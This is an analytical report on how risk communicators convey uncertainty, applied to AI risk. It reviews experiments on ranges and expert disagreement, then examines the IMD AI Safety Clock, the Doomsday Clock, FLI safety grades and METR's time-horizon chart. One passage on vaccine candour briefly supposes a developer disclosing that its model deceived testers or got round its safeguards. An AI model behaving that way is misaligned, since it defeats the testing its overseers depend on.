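People might react differently to uncertainty in forecasts than in figures about the present. They may forgive it, since nobody can know the future, or they may trust forecasts less to begin with. In a second study, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 people in the UK either the average number of daily deaths in the past week (555, range 439 to 698) or the number that modellers expected for the coming week (591, range 371 to 1,081). The range did no detectable harm in either case. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number but not in its source. The comparison between past and future figures is imperfect because the researchers would show only real figures during an epidemic, and the real forecast had a much wider range. Forecasting deaths for the next week is also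 less ambitious than forecasting what AI will do by 2030.

Ranges may do so little harm partly because many readers skip over them. In the second study, readers who saw a range rated the number as no more uncertain than readers who saw no range. But Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 experiment in which people trusted scientists less after reading a range for future deaths than after reading a single number.

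Neither team found that a range ever raised trust, even though people say they want candour. *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications* found that most of the German residents surveyed preferred open communication about scientific uncertainty during the pandemic. The case for ranges is therefore that they inform people with little loss of trust. A publisher who adds them to seem more trustworthy will probably be disappointed, at least at first.

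### When candour changes what people do

Candour can raise people's trust while making them less willing to do what the communicator wants. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. The experiments compared vague messages about a vaccine with messages that openly described its good or bad features. Openness about bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

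The vaccine messages disclosed drawbacks rather than a margin of error. The closest parallel in AI is a developer reporting that its model deceived testers or got round its safeguards. If people respond as they did to the vaccine messages, they will be warier of the model but more inclined to believe the company. The company would lose customers immediately and gain credibility that may only matter later, which gives it a reason to stay vague.

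Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, rewrote persuasive texts from official sources as balanced ones that gave benefits and risks, stated uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings. In April 2021 they tested versions of a text about COVID-19 vaccines on 2,928 UK adults who had not yet had one. Readers trusted the balanced and persuasive versions about equally. Those who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced version more and felt less anger at it, while the 14% keenest on the vaccines trusted the persuasive one slightly more. In a second study, on nuclear power, readers trusted the balanced text more, but readers of the persuasive text were more supportive of nuclear power afterward.

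A campaigner would regard the nuclear result as a failure for balanced messaging, but someone who wants to inform people would not, since readers found the message more credible and made up their own minds. The vaccine result matters to both, because vaccine doubters responded best to balance, and a group that warns about AI mostly needs to reach people who are not yet worried.

### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

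The studies so far measured trust immediately after people read a message. Giving a range may be more valuable later, if a single figure would have proved wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues tested this in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022). They surveyed 328 UK adults in November 2020, before most people had heard how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked. Participants imagined a government representative announcing a vaccine. In one version, the representative confirmed that it was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. In the other, the representative said it was between 50% and 70% effective, explained that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and said it would "hopefully" reduce infections. All participants then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%.

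Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. Afterwards both measures fell in both groups, but they fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had heard the confident announcement. The cautious announcement was also wrong, since 40% is outside its range of 50% to 70%, but it damaged trust in the speaker less. Perhaps the warning that the data were limited protected the speaker more than the range did. The experiment can't settle this because the two announcements differed in their figures, their explanations and the strength of their promises.

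In a two-stage survey experiment in December 2020, Stedtnitz et al. found that showing people a confidence interval around a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not reduce their belief in the statistics. When the results were then worse than expected but still inside the interval, people who had seen the interval kept more of their confidence in the vaccine than those who had not. Neither experiment covers a projection that reverses several times.

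Batteux and colleagues also cite research on intelligence forecasts, which is closer to the problem of rare disasters. After learning that a terrorist attack had happened, people saw the earlier forecasts and found forecasters who had stated their uncertainty more credible and less to blame. An AI developer that gives a low risk estimate before a serious accident would presumably also be judged on whether it had stated its uncertainty.

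### Disagreement among experts

Disagreement among experts poses a different problem from a range around one estimate, because readers have to decide whom to believe. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) sorted 68 experiments, with 38,947 participants, by the kind of uncertainty in the message. Some messages mentioned a gap in knowledge, some gave an error range or a probability, some described disagreement among experts or in the evidence, and a few said only that science can change.

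Most of the harmful effects came from messages about expert disagreement, and the reviewers found no case in which such a message had a positive overall effect. Messages that gave error ranges or probabilities had positive effects or none, and messages about gaps in knowledge had mixed effects. The reviewers offer three possible explanations. People may prefer vagueness to conflict. They may also judge a claim by a rough average of expert opinion, which news of disagreement can shift. Finally, disagreement is the only one of the four kinds of uncertainty that gives direct evidence against the claim.

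That review counted the direction of the results but not their size, and many of the experiments had very small samples. A later analysis makes the contrast look weaker. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that disagreement lowered people's attitudes by 0.12 of a standard deviation, while error ranges and other technical uncertainty lowered them by 0.15. Neither changed how credible people found the message. Messages about limits to knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09. The effect of disagreement also depends on the topic. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019), an experiment with 2,247 Americans, found that disagreement did some harm to messages about climate change but none to messages about genetically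 modified food or dangerous machinery. Disagreement still looks like the riskiest kind of uncertainty to report, but the average harm is small.

In their review, Gustafson and Rice count an effect as negative if people believe the message less, find it less credible or are less willing to follow its advice. But when experts really are divided, a reader who becomes less sure has understood the situation correctly. A message does harm when it makes experts seem more divided than they are. The review describes experiments in which stories casting doubt on vaccine safety led readers to believe that scientists disagreed about it. In another experiment, a hedge did not have this effect because the story also explained where the weight of evidence lay.

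For AI risk, this favours reporting how many experts hold each view over pairing one alarmed expert with one relaxed one, though even that will not work on everyone. In another experiment in the review, showing stronger agreement among experts increased support for environmental policies among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who did not, possibly because they suspected collusion.

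### Stating the quality of the evidence

Writers usually convey indirect uncertainty with a label or a sentence about the evidence, and these have larger effects than a range. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 US adults a graphic in which eye protection cut the chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission from 16% to 5.5%. In the first of two trials, the graphic labelled the evidence either "high" or "low" quality (or certainty). Readers who saw the "low" label trusted the information less, thought eye protection less effective and were less inclined to wear it.

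The second trial added a version with no label. Trust averaged 4.07 out of seven for "low", 4.48 for no label and 4.68 for "high", and only "low" differed reliably from the others. The label's effect on willingness to wear eye protection did not reappear. The trust ratings suggest that readers who are told nothing about the evidence assume it is fairly good. If the same is true of AI, people probably put too much trust in a clock setting or a safety grade that comes with no comment on its evidence. Adding "low quality" will probably reduce trust in the number, as it is meant to.

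Readers also have to understand the uncertainty label. For *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) showed 543 people in the United States and 452 in Norway summaries of a trial of wearing glasses to avoid COVID-19. Some summaries described the uncertainty in plain language, some used the standard terms of GRADE, a system medical reviewers use to rate evidence, and some didn't state it explicitly. In the US, 37% of readers correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was after reading plain language, compared with 33% after GRADE terms and 21% after no explicit statement. In Norway, the figures were 53%, 42% and 42%.

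In the same trials, most readers misinterpreted the statistical uncertainty even when they were given a margin of error. Between 21% and 36% chose the right interpretation, depending on the country and the version, compared with almost nobody when no margin of error was given. The finding that ranges preserve trust still stands, but unchanged trust is poor evidence that people have understood the uncertainty.

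### The IPCC's calibrated words

Official reports often need words as well as numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its probability terms fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The IPCC uses a separate confidence scale, from "very low" to "very high", to rate the strength of the evidence and the agreement among experts. It can therefore report direct and indirect uncertainty separately, which would be impossible with a single word such as "probably".

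Most readers do not know the probabilities the IPCC assigns to its terms. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the wording on the public in many countries and found that people place the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. They take "very likely" to mean less than 90% and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%. Printing the numerical range beside the word brings readers closer to the intended meaning. Van der Bles and colleagues also cite a series of studies in which people differed considerably over what words such as "likely" mean.

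An AI report that borrowed the IPCC's likelihood terms without the numbers would understate harms that are nearly certain and overstate catastrophes that its experts consider remote. "Very unlikely" also covers both 9% and one in a million, which governments would treat very differently.

### How the two international AI reports express doubt

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the July preliminary report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 experts, both use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem governments face when they have to act before the evidence is complete. Bengio and colleagues explain that acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

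Bengio and colleagues mostly state their doubts in plain words attached to particular claims. They separate risks that are already causing documented harm from those that are more uncertain but could be severe. On AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail, they write that the harms are well documented but that systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited. This expresses indirect uncertainty well, because readers learn both that the problem is real and that nobody has a reliable count.

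Their summary is less helpful on the future. It describes three plausible paths for AI progress to 2030: a slowdown or plateau, for example because of shortages of data or energy; continued improvement at recent rates; and dramatic acceleration, for example because AI speeds up AI research. The passage does not indicate how likely each path is, so a reader could take "plausible" to mean that all three are equally likely or that one is a remote possibility. In his foreword, Bengio promises more specific scenarios and forecasts, using new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

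The UN panel has a mandate to record scientific disagreements as well as consensus. A disclaimer at the front says that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Bengio and colleagues include a similar notice, which adds that their report does not necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor. Such notices are honest and probably unavoidable with so many authors. But by themselves they work like the vague sentence in the trust experiments, because readers learn that there is disagreement but not which findings to be careful about. A note on each disputed finding, saying how the experts divide, would tell them much more.

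The panel's summary conveys uncertainty better for some numbers than for others. It cites one study's finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, which gives readers a range and shows how narrow the source is. It also reports that AI-assisted screening of scientific literature "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings", which has three hedges but no range. Judging by the experiments, in which readers overlooked the word "estimated", many people will remember only the 60%.

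Much of this caution disappeared when the report reached the press. The panel describes its findings as preliminary and calls for "a commitment to revision". In the United Nations (2026) press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called the divides the report describes "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, was more careful, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement still doesn't indicate how likely such harm is, so some readers may conclude that catastrophe is likely and others that scientists never guarantee anything.

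### Rewriting a bare claim

The experiments suggest how to write a better message, although applying them to AI is an inference. Risk research has led to similar advice. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving a probability as an interval and adding a judgment of how strong the underlying knowledge is. In the studies of AI hiring tools it reviewed, 75% of results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

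Take a claim that often features in arguments about AI risk: "AI can now do 12 hours of skilled work." It comes from METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. With a range, a statement of evidence quality and an account of what would change it, the claim could read:

> Claude Opus 4.6 has about an even chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person 12 hours (range 5 to 66 hours). The evidence for the upper part of that range is weak. METR had no test task longer than 30 hours, and for most of the long tasks it guessed how long people would need instead of measuring it. The estimate would rise if the model kept succeeding on tasks longer than 30 hours, and fall if it failed most 10-hour tasks in a larger test.

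The first sentence keeps the central figure and puts the range right after it, the format that reduced trust least in the experiments. It also corrects the common belief that the model works alone for 12 hours. The next two sentences give the reasons for the uncertainty in plain words instead of using a label such as "low certainty". They also explain that the top of the range is more than twice as long as any task METR had tested, which the range alone doesn't show. The last sentence prepares readers for a revision, as the cautious vaccine announcement did, and names results that somebody could check. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, so a publisher using this message today would need to update it first.

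The new version is about ten times as long as the original, so journalists will cut it. A publisher can supply a short form, such as "12 hours (5 to 66), weak evidence at the top end", and use it wherever the number appears, including in the data that other sites collect automatically. The word "weak" will probably reduce trust in the figure, and it should, given METR's own warning about its longest measurements.

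The same treatment is harder to apply to "AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years", which is a personal judgment. Only the person who gave it can supply an interval. Wilson and colleagues suggest explaining such intervals through familiar events. For example, "between 25% and 50%" means at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as one head in one toss.

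A publisher could report a group's estimates, but the format might mislead. For example, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament could appear as "3% (0.25% to 12%)", which looks like a margin of error but shows how far the experts disagree. It would be clearer to write that half the experts gave a figure between 0.25% and 12%, that the rest gave lower or higher figures, and that none has a track record on events of this kind. Some readers will then believe the 3% less, with good reason.

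## How people read colours, levels, clocks and grades

Colours, alert levels, clock times and letter grades have no obvious place for the range that a publisher can print beside a number. Whoever sets these signals has already weighed the evidence, and readers see only the result. Studies of disease maps and storm warnings have found that many readers do not come away with the judgment the publisher intended.

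### What a band hides

A scale of levels divides a continuous quantity into a few named or coloured bands. This hides large differences within a band and makes small differences across a boundary look large.

In the spring of 2020, the public health department of the US state of Georgia published a map that coloured each county by its number of confirmed COVID-19 cases. *Policies to influence perceptions about COVID-19 risk* (Engel, Rodden and Tabellini, 2022) reproduces the 19 May version, which had five bands of equal width. The lightest ran from 1 to 760 cases and the darkest from 3,036 to 3,795. A county with 5 cases therefore had the same colour as one with 750, but one with 770 had a different colour. Outside the Atlanta area, only one county was above the lowest band.

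The map also ignored population. A rural county of 30,000 people with 750 cases would get the lightest colour, and a city county of a million people with 3,500 cases would get the darkest, even though the rural county has about seven times as many cases per person.

The department also redrew its bands as the highest count rose, so a county's colour could lighten even as its cases increased. On 27 March, a county with 200 cases would have had the second-darkest colour. On 9 April, a county with 250 would have had the lightest colour used for any county with cases. Engel and colleagues write that the maps gave a false impression of stasis while hospitals in the rural south-west of the state were overwhelmed. A publisher can also change a map's colours by changing the quantity they represent, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did with its COVID-19 county map in 2022.

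After public health experts criticised the Georgia map, the department added a link to a second map showing cases per 100,000 people. This was a fairer comparison, but the second map also used bands, and by 19 May the darkest band covered rates from 414 to 2,502, a sixfold difference.

In June 2020, Engel and colleagues showed 1,751 Georgians one of the two maps, chosen at random. Two-thirds had already consulted the department's maps. Of those who saw the case counts, 53.2% thought the virus was more of an urban problem than a rural one, compared with 44.5% of those who saw the rates. Rates were in fact higher in much of rural Georgia than in Atlanta. People who saw the rate map were also more worried about the virus spreading in the state, by just over half a point on a ten-point scale, which is roughly the difference in worry between women and men.

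In Atlanta and the one other county that was dark on both maps, the choice of map did not affect how much people feared catching the virus. Elsewhere, the rate map raised this fear by a little under half a point, nearly to the level in Atlanta. Support for a slow reopening of businesses rose only slightly, and views on masks, handwashing and staying away from others did not change.

The two maps counted different things and placed their bands differently, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the bands. The result is still uncomfortable for anyone who designs a public indicator, because both maps were accurate and came from the same data.

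### Putting the words and colours in order

Readers of a scale also need to know which level is worse. The Storm Prediction Center, the US government office that forecasts tornadoes and severe thunderstorms, publishes an outlook with five levels. Its forecasters estimate the probability of severe weather within 25 miles of any point and translate that probability into a word and a colour.

Until 2014 the scale had only three named levels: Slight, Moderate and High. Bill Bunting, the centre's chief of forecast operations, told Hutch Post (2021) that many people looked only at the word, not the probabilities, and so may have missed important information. Emergency managers also complained that Slight covered several different probabilities. The centre therefore added Marginal and Enhanced, so that nearly any change in the probabilities would change the level. It had to put both below Moderate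 because emergency managers used Moderate and High to trigger their own operations and did not want those levels changed.

The change reduced the problem of wide bands but created another. In *Colorful Language* (2021), Ernst, Ripberger and colleagues asked 3,006 US adults, sampled to match the population, to rank the five words from lowest to highest risk and then do the same with the five colours. They showed the words and colours in random order, without the map.

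| Ranking | Lowest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Highest | Share giving this order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official words | Marginal | Slight | Enhanced | Moderate | High | 6.8% |
| Commonest answer | Slight | Marginal | Moderate | Enhanced | High | 16.8% |
| Official colours | Green | Yellow | Orange | Red | Magenta | 11.7% |
| Commonest answer | Green | Yellow | Orange | Magenta | Red | 15.9% |

About 14 people in 15 put the five words in the wrong order. That is still better than random guessing, which would give the official order less than 1% of the time because there are 120 possible orders. Over 60% correctly put High at the top, but people confused the middle levels. The person most likely to be hurt is someone who hears that the risk is "moderate" and relaxes, since Moderate is the second-highest level. Most people saw red as the worst colour and didn't know where to put magenta.

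People who were better with numbers did better on both tasks. In the statistical model, the most numerate had a 16% chance of ordering the words correctly, against 6% for the least numerate. For colours, the chances were 30% and 6%. Black participants were less likely than white participants to give the official colour order (3% against 10%), and people over 75 less likely than people under 30 (5% against 18%).

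These figures probably understate how well people read the real map, which nests the colours like a target and so suggests their order. The survey also had no "don't know" option, so it counted some people who skipped the question as having answered at random. But broadcasters and friends often pass on the word without the map, and the survey is a fair test of how well people understand the word alone.

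The centre was still using the five words in March 2026, when it began adding forecasts of how intense the storms would be, according to FOX Weather's *NOAA's Storm Prediction Center debuts revamp to severe weather outlooks this season* (2026). People cannot tell from a level based on the probability of severe weather whether to expect damaged roofs or destroyed towns. In experiments, information about intensity made both the public and emergency managers more concerned, by an amount that depended on the design of the graphic.

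AI developers invent names for their risk levels and could easily repeat the storm forecasters' mistake. A number such as "level 4 of 5" avoids most of this problem because readers don't have to guess whether 4 is worse than 3. The Storm Prediction Center includes such numbers in its guide to the outlook. Developers could also run the ranking survey before they publish a scale, rather than several years later.

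### Colour vision and legends

About one man in 12 and one woman in 200 of northern European descent have trouble telling red from green, and many warning scales run between those colours. Ernst and colleagues did not analyse colour vision as a factor, so their results do not show how such readers manage. If a green and a red are about equally bright, some people will see two similar browns. A scale that runs from light to dark in a single colour avoids this problem, and so does printing the level's name or number on the map.

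Readers' preferences are a poor guide to which colour scales they read correctly. Ernst and colleagues cite one study in which the public preferred rainbow-coloured storm-surge forecasts to single-colour ones, and another in which people read rainbow-coloured rain maps less accurately than single-colour ones. Participants in the rain study thought the rainbow had too many colours, but wanted more colours in the single-colour version to pick out the heaviest rain.

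A legend, which explains what each colour means, can fix some of these problems, but readers may not use it well. Ernst and colleagues cite research in which the colours and legends on US climate outlooks confused people, and other work showing that the confusion is worse for people who do not speak English. The clearest evidence comes from COVID-19 maps. In *Exposure to Common Geographic COVID-19 Prevalence Maps and Public Knowledge*, Thorpe, Scherer and colleagues (2021) showed 2,676 US adults one of six widely used maps, or no map, in May 2020. They then asked participants about total cases and cases per person, and those given a map could still look at it while answering.

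People who saw a map of total cases scored 0.60 out of 1 on questions about totals, while people who saw a map of cases per person scored 0.46. On questions about cases per person, the first group scored 0.42 and the second 0.56. Many people seem to have used whichever quantity their map showed to answer both kinds of question. People who saw no map also scored 0.60 on total cases, so the per-person maps seem to have left viewers knowing less about totals than if they had seen no map.

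Thorpe and colleagues found that mapping totals rather than rates made no difference to how much risk people saw, which seems to contradict the Georgia result. The results probably differ because totals and rates gave rural Georgians opposite impressions of their own county, while Thorpe and colleagues used national maps. They also found that people who saw any map were slightly more optimistic about the next two weeks than people who saw none (4.02 against 3.77 on a seven-point scale).

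### The terrorism colours that stayed yellow

The United States introduced a colour scale for terrorism, the Homeland Security Advisory System, in March 2002 and used it for nine years, during which the level hardly ever changed. The levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). According to the Columbus, Georgia Office of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System*, each colour was meant to reflect both the probability of an attack and its potential gravity.

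The system started at yellow. Between September 2002 and January 2004, the government raised the whole country to orange five times, for 93 days in all. After that it raised the level only for particular sectors, such as finance, public transport or aviation. It used red once, for three days in August 2006, for flights from Britain. It never used blue or green. The national colour was yellow about 97% of the time, so anyone who guessed yellow without checking would nearly always have been right.

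A task force reviewed the system in 2009. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records its main finding, that the colours worked reasonably well for the emergency services and other institutions but did a poor job of giving the public useful information. Security Debrief quotes the task force's harsher verdict of "indifference" at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. Fran Townsend, who co-chaired the review, said members felt that the level went up but there was no real system for bringing it down. Officials have an understandable reason not to lower it, since they would be blamed if an attack followed but are not blamed for leaving it at yellow.

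Even people close to the subject lost track of the colours. At the council's meeting, one member assumed that most big cities had been on orange permanently since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the chair replied that most of the country was on yellow. The Heritage Foundation's *The Current Threat Level*, a paper in favour of scrapping the colours, reverses the two lowest levels, putting blue below green.

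The colours worked better for institutions because institutions had procedures for responding to them. *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, compares the colours with the US armed forces' DEFCON scale, where military units have specific things to do whenever the level moves. The public had no such instructions, apart from much-mocked advice to buy plastic sheeting and duct tape. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* also lists vague warnings and a lack of specific protective measures among the system's problems.

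The task force split evenly on whether to keep the colours, which half its members thought clear and powerful. They agreed on nearly everything else, including three levels instead of five, blue as the normal setting, alerts for particular places and industries, and advice on what to do. The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* reports that they also wanted any raised alert to lapse within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. The government dropped the colours in 2011. The alerts that replaced them carry an expected expiry date, according to Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*.

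This is a panel's verdict rather than an experiment, so it can't show how the colours would have worked over those nine years with better advice attached to each. Half the reviewers would have kept the colours, so the case is weak evidence against colour itself. It is much stronger evidence against a scale that rarely moves, has no rule for moving down and doesn't tell people what to do.

### What a minute means on the AI Safety Clock

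IMD's AI Safety Clock has the opposite problem from the terrorism colours, since it moves often. IMD assesses AI's sophistication (how well systems reason), autonomy (how far they act without people) and execution (how far they can affect the physical world, including infrastructure and weapons). It weighs these against the state of regulation, using its news dashboard, desk research and expert opinion. IMD does not publish a formula for converting these assessments into minutes.

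IMD (2024) modelled the clock on the Doomsday Clock and has moved it four times since the launch, always forward.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | First setting |
| December 2024 | 26 | AI agents, open-source models, closer ties with the military |
| Early 2025 | 24 | Open-source progress, US deregulation, AI agents |
| September 2025 | 20 | Use of AI in weapons, rise of AI agents |
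| March 2026 | 18 | AI agents in everyday business use, more capable models, military use, diverging regulation |

The clock's page still showed 18 minutes in early September 2026.

Readers are likely to misjudge how much a minute represents because they picture the wrong dial. When IMD (2024) announced the December 2024 move, it mentioned that the clock runs only from 11 pm to midnight and called three minutes "a major bump" for that reason. On a one-hour dial, 18 minutes is 30% of the total, but a reader who pictures a whole day will think only about 1% is left. The clock started at "29 minutes to midnight", which sounds more alarming than its actual position just past the halfway point.

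The minutes on IMD's clock may not all represent the same amount of danger. IMD moved the clock three minutes in December 2024, when many of the AI agents it cited were experimental or not yet on sale, but only two in March 2026, when it judged that agents had reached mainstream use. If minutes were equal units, the early announcements would have added 50% more danger than the later adoption. IMD may believe that, or each minute may represent more danger as the clock nears midnight, or the team may judge each move afresh.

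A minute also cannot stand for a probability, because IMD says it does not make predictions. The safest reading is that IMD's team was more worried in March 2026 than it had been six months earlier. The minutes make that judgement look precise, and a newspaper that reports an "11-minute" advance treats the team's opinion as a measurement.

IMD argues that even a very capable and autonomous system poses limited risk if it cannot act on the world, so the three dimensions work more like factors that multiply than items on a list. Readers would therefore want to know which dimension is limiting the risk. A single clock cannot show this, so three separate dials would be a better display. IMD also says that good regulation could turn the clock back, but readers cannot tell how much regulation it would take to move it back a minute.

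### The Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. In January 2026 it set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. Dutch Caribbean News' *Symbolic Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight amid ‘catastrophic risks’* (2026) lists the reasons as nuclear weapons, climate change, biotechnology and new threats from AI.

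Readers can learn very little about AI in particular from this reading. The Bulletin does not divide the 85 seconds among the threats, so the clock could move closer to midnight in a year when AI became safer, if an arms treaty collapsed. The Bulletin's clock has a better record than IMD's of moving both ways. In 1991, at the end of the Cold War, the Bulletin set it back to 17 minutes to midnight.

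Comparing the times on the two clocks makes no sense, because the Bulletin's midnight stands for the destruction of civilisation and IMD's stands for the point at which uncontrolled AI could do significant harm. IMD's 18 minutes is nearly 13 times as far from midnight as the Bulletin's 85 seconds, so a person who took both clocks at face value would conclude that humanity is closer to destroying itself than to building an AI system that could cause serious damage.

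The Bulletin also has little room left to move the clock forward. A one-minute move would have used up a seventh of the remaining time in 1947 and more than two-thirds of it in 2026. The Bulletin now moves the clock by seconds, and a casual reader may well think January's four-second move was trivial. If the outlook keeps getting worse, the moves will have to get smaller still, just when the Bulletin most wants people to notice them.

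### Letter grades for AI companies

Letter grades have an advantage over storm words and clock times because anyone who went to school under the A to F system already knows their order. The Future of Life Institute uses them in its AI Safety Index. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment and existential safety, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven reviewers with backgrounds in AI research, governance and advocacy gave each company a grade from A to F in each domain. The institute converted the grades to the American grade-point scale (from 4 for an A to 0 for an F) and averaged them.

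The Future of Life Institute publishes only these averages, which are sensitive to one person's opinion. If one of the seven reviewers lowered a company's grade in a domain from a B to a D, its average in that domain would fall by 0.29, about the difference between a C and a C-minus. Reviewers also decide for themselves how to weight each indicator, so two of them could agree on all the facts and still give different grades.

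This makes small changes hard to interpret. Between editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and Elon Musk's xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute gives reasons for both changes, including a more detailed safety framework at Meta, and the changes may well be justified. But without the spread of grades, readers cannot tell a real change from one or two reviewers changing their minds. The institute quotes some reviewers' remarks, such as that companies' plans for existential safety are "entirely inadequate", but does not say how many of the seven reviewers agreed.

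The index judges companies' practices, so Anthropic's first place does not mean that its models are the least dangerous. A careful company with a very powerful model could pose more risk than a careless company with a weak one. The French company Mistral came last because it had poor safety benchmark results and no published safety framework. Some grades do not mainly reflect the company's own efforts. The institute writes that the ratings of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect China's regulatory environment.

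Readers can also easily mistake a high place in the table for a good grade. No company scored above a C-minus on existential safety, and most had a D or lower. Because the institute's reviewers grade against fixed standards rather than on a curve, readers can see that even the leaders did badly, which they couldn't see from a ranking alone.

### Do these devices get attention?

Makers of clocks and grades can reply that they never meant them as measuring instruments. IMD says its clock is a way to raise awareness without causing alarm, and that it pitches the clock to mainstream media to reach people outside universities and business.

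There is some evidence that clocks and grades get noticed. The Future of Life Institute lists 11 outlets that covered its winter 2025 index, including The New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters, and six that covered the first edition a year earlier. The institute compiled these lists itself, but the coverage is easy to check. The Bulletin's annual Doomsday Clock announcement often attracts news media around the world. IMD adds that the clock has effectively raised awareness of nuclear risk, but offers no evidence for this.

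A reading can change meaning when it is repeated elsewhere, even if the number stays the same. In September 2026, 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026) put "85 seconds from extinction" in its headline beside a warning that AI is the atomic bomb of this era. The article explains that the clock covers several threats, but someone who read only the headline would think the 85 seconds were about AI. The Future of Life Institute did something similar in its newsletter, which goes to more than 70,000 people, with *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026).

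Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist who works with the Bulletin, argues that talking about the risk in public is worthwhile in itself. 凤凰网 reports that he was pleased when an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from AI became news, because the world could finally discuss the danger. Arms-control treaties did follow decades of public worry about nuclear war, but those decades also included the Cuban missile crisis and the arms race, so it is impossible to say how much the Bulletin's clock contributed.

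Press coverage shows how many people may have seen a reading, but not what they understood. IMD could find out with a short survey asking people what midnight stands for, how long the dial is and whether a move from 18 minutes to 16 would change anything they do. The Georgia experiment is a reason to expect modest results, since even a map of people's own counties changed their opinions but not their behaviour.

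Grades may work better on companies than on the public. The index lists changes that would raise each company's score with fairly modest effort, which gives executives something to act on that a clock doesn't give voters. Meta's more detailed framework and higher ranking might be an example. But the institute also notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, so the law may have influenced them more than the grades did.

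## How to draw a trend whose size is uncertain

A chart, unlike a clock or a grade, can show how something is changing and, with a range around each point, how sure the publisher is. But people often mistake drawings of uncertainty for something else. Research on pandemic charts and weather forecasts shows how this happens, and it applies directly to METR's chart of time horizons, a well-known trend chart in AI.

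### What people see in scales, cones and dots

A quantity that doubles at a steady pace appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis and as a steepening curve on a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts. Romano, Sotis, Dominioni and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed Americans the same death figures on one axis or the other. Asked whether more people had died in one week or another, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, against 41% of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions and held different views on policy. The effect on policy views may not generalize. Sevi and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment in Canada and found, in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*, that the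 choice of axis did not change support for confinement.

METR's chart is usually seen with a logarithmic axis, which makes very fast growth look like a steady climb and makes the uncertainty look smaller. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval fills about a fifth of the height of a logarithmic axis from one second to 30 hours, but more than three-fifths of a linear axis ending at 30 hours. However, a linear axis squashes every early model against the bottom, which hides the long history that makes the trend credible. Offering both axes, as the UK's COVID-19 dashboard did, seems the best compromise.

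The choice of quantity also matters. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla et al., 2022) tested 34 charts of the same deaths on 2,549 people, each of whom saw one chart. Running totals consistently raised people's perception of the risk to themselves and others, while weekly deaths raised or lowered it depending on the design. Forecast charts with predictions from six or more models raised perceived risk more than other forecast charts did, so a publisher who adds forecasts to be open may also alarm readers.

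A line through record-setting AI models can only go up, because a weaker model doesn't erase an earlier record. The line is likely to rise even in a year when most new models are disappointing.

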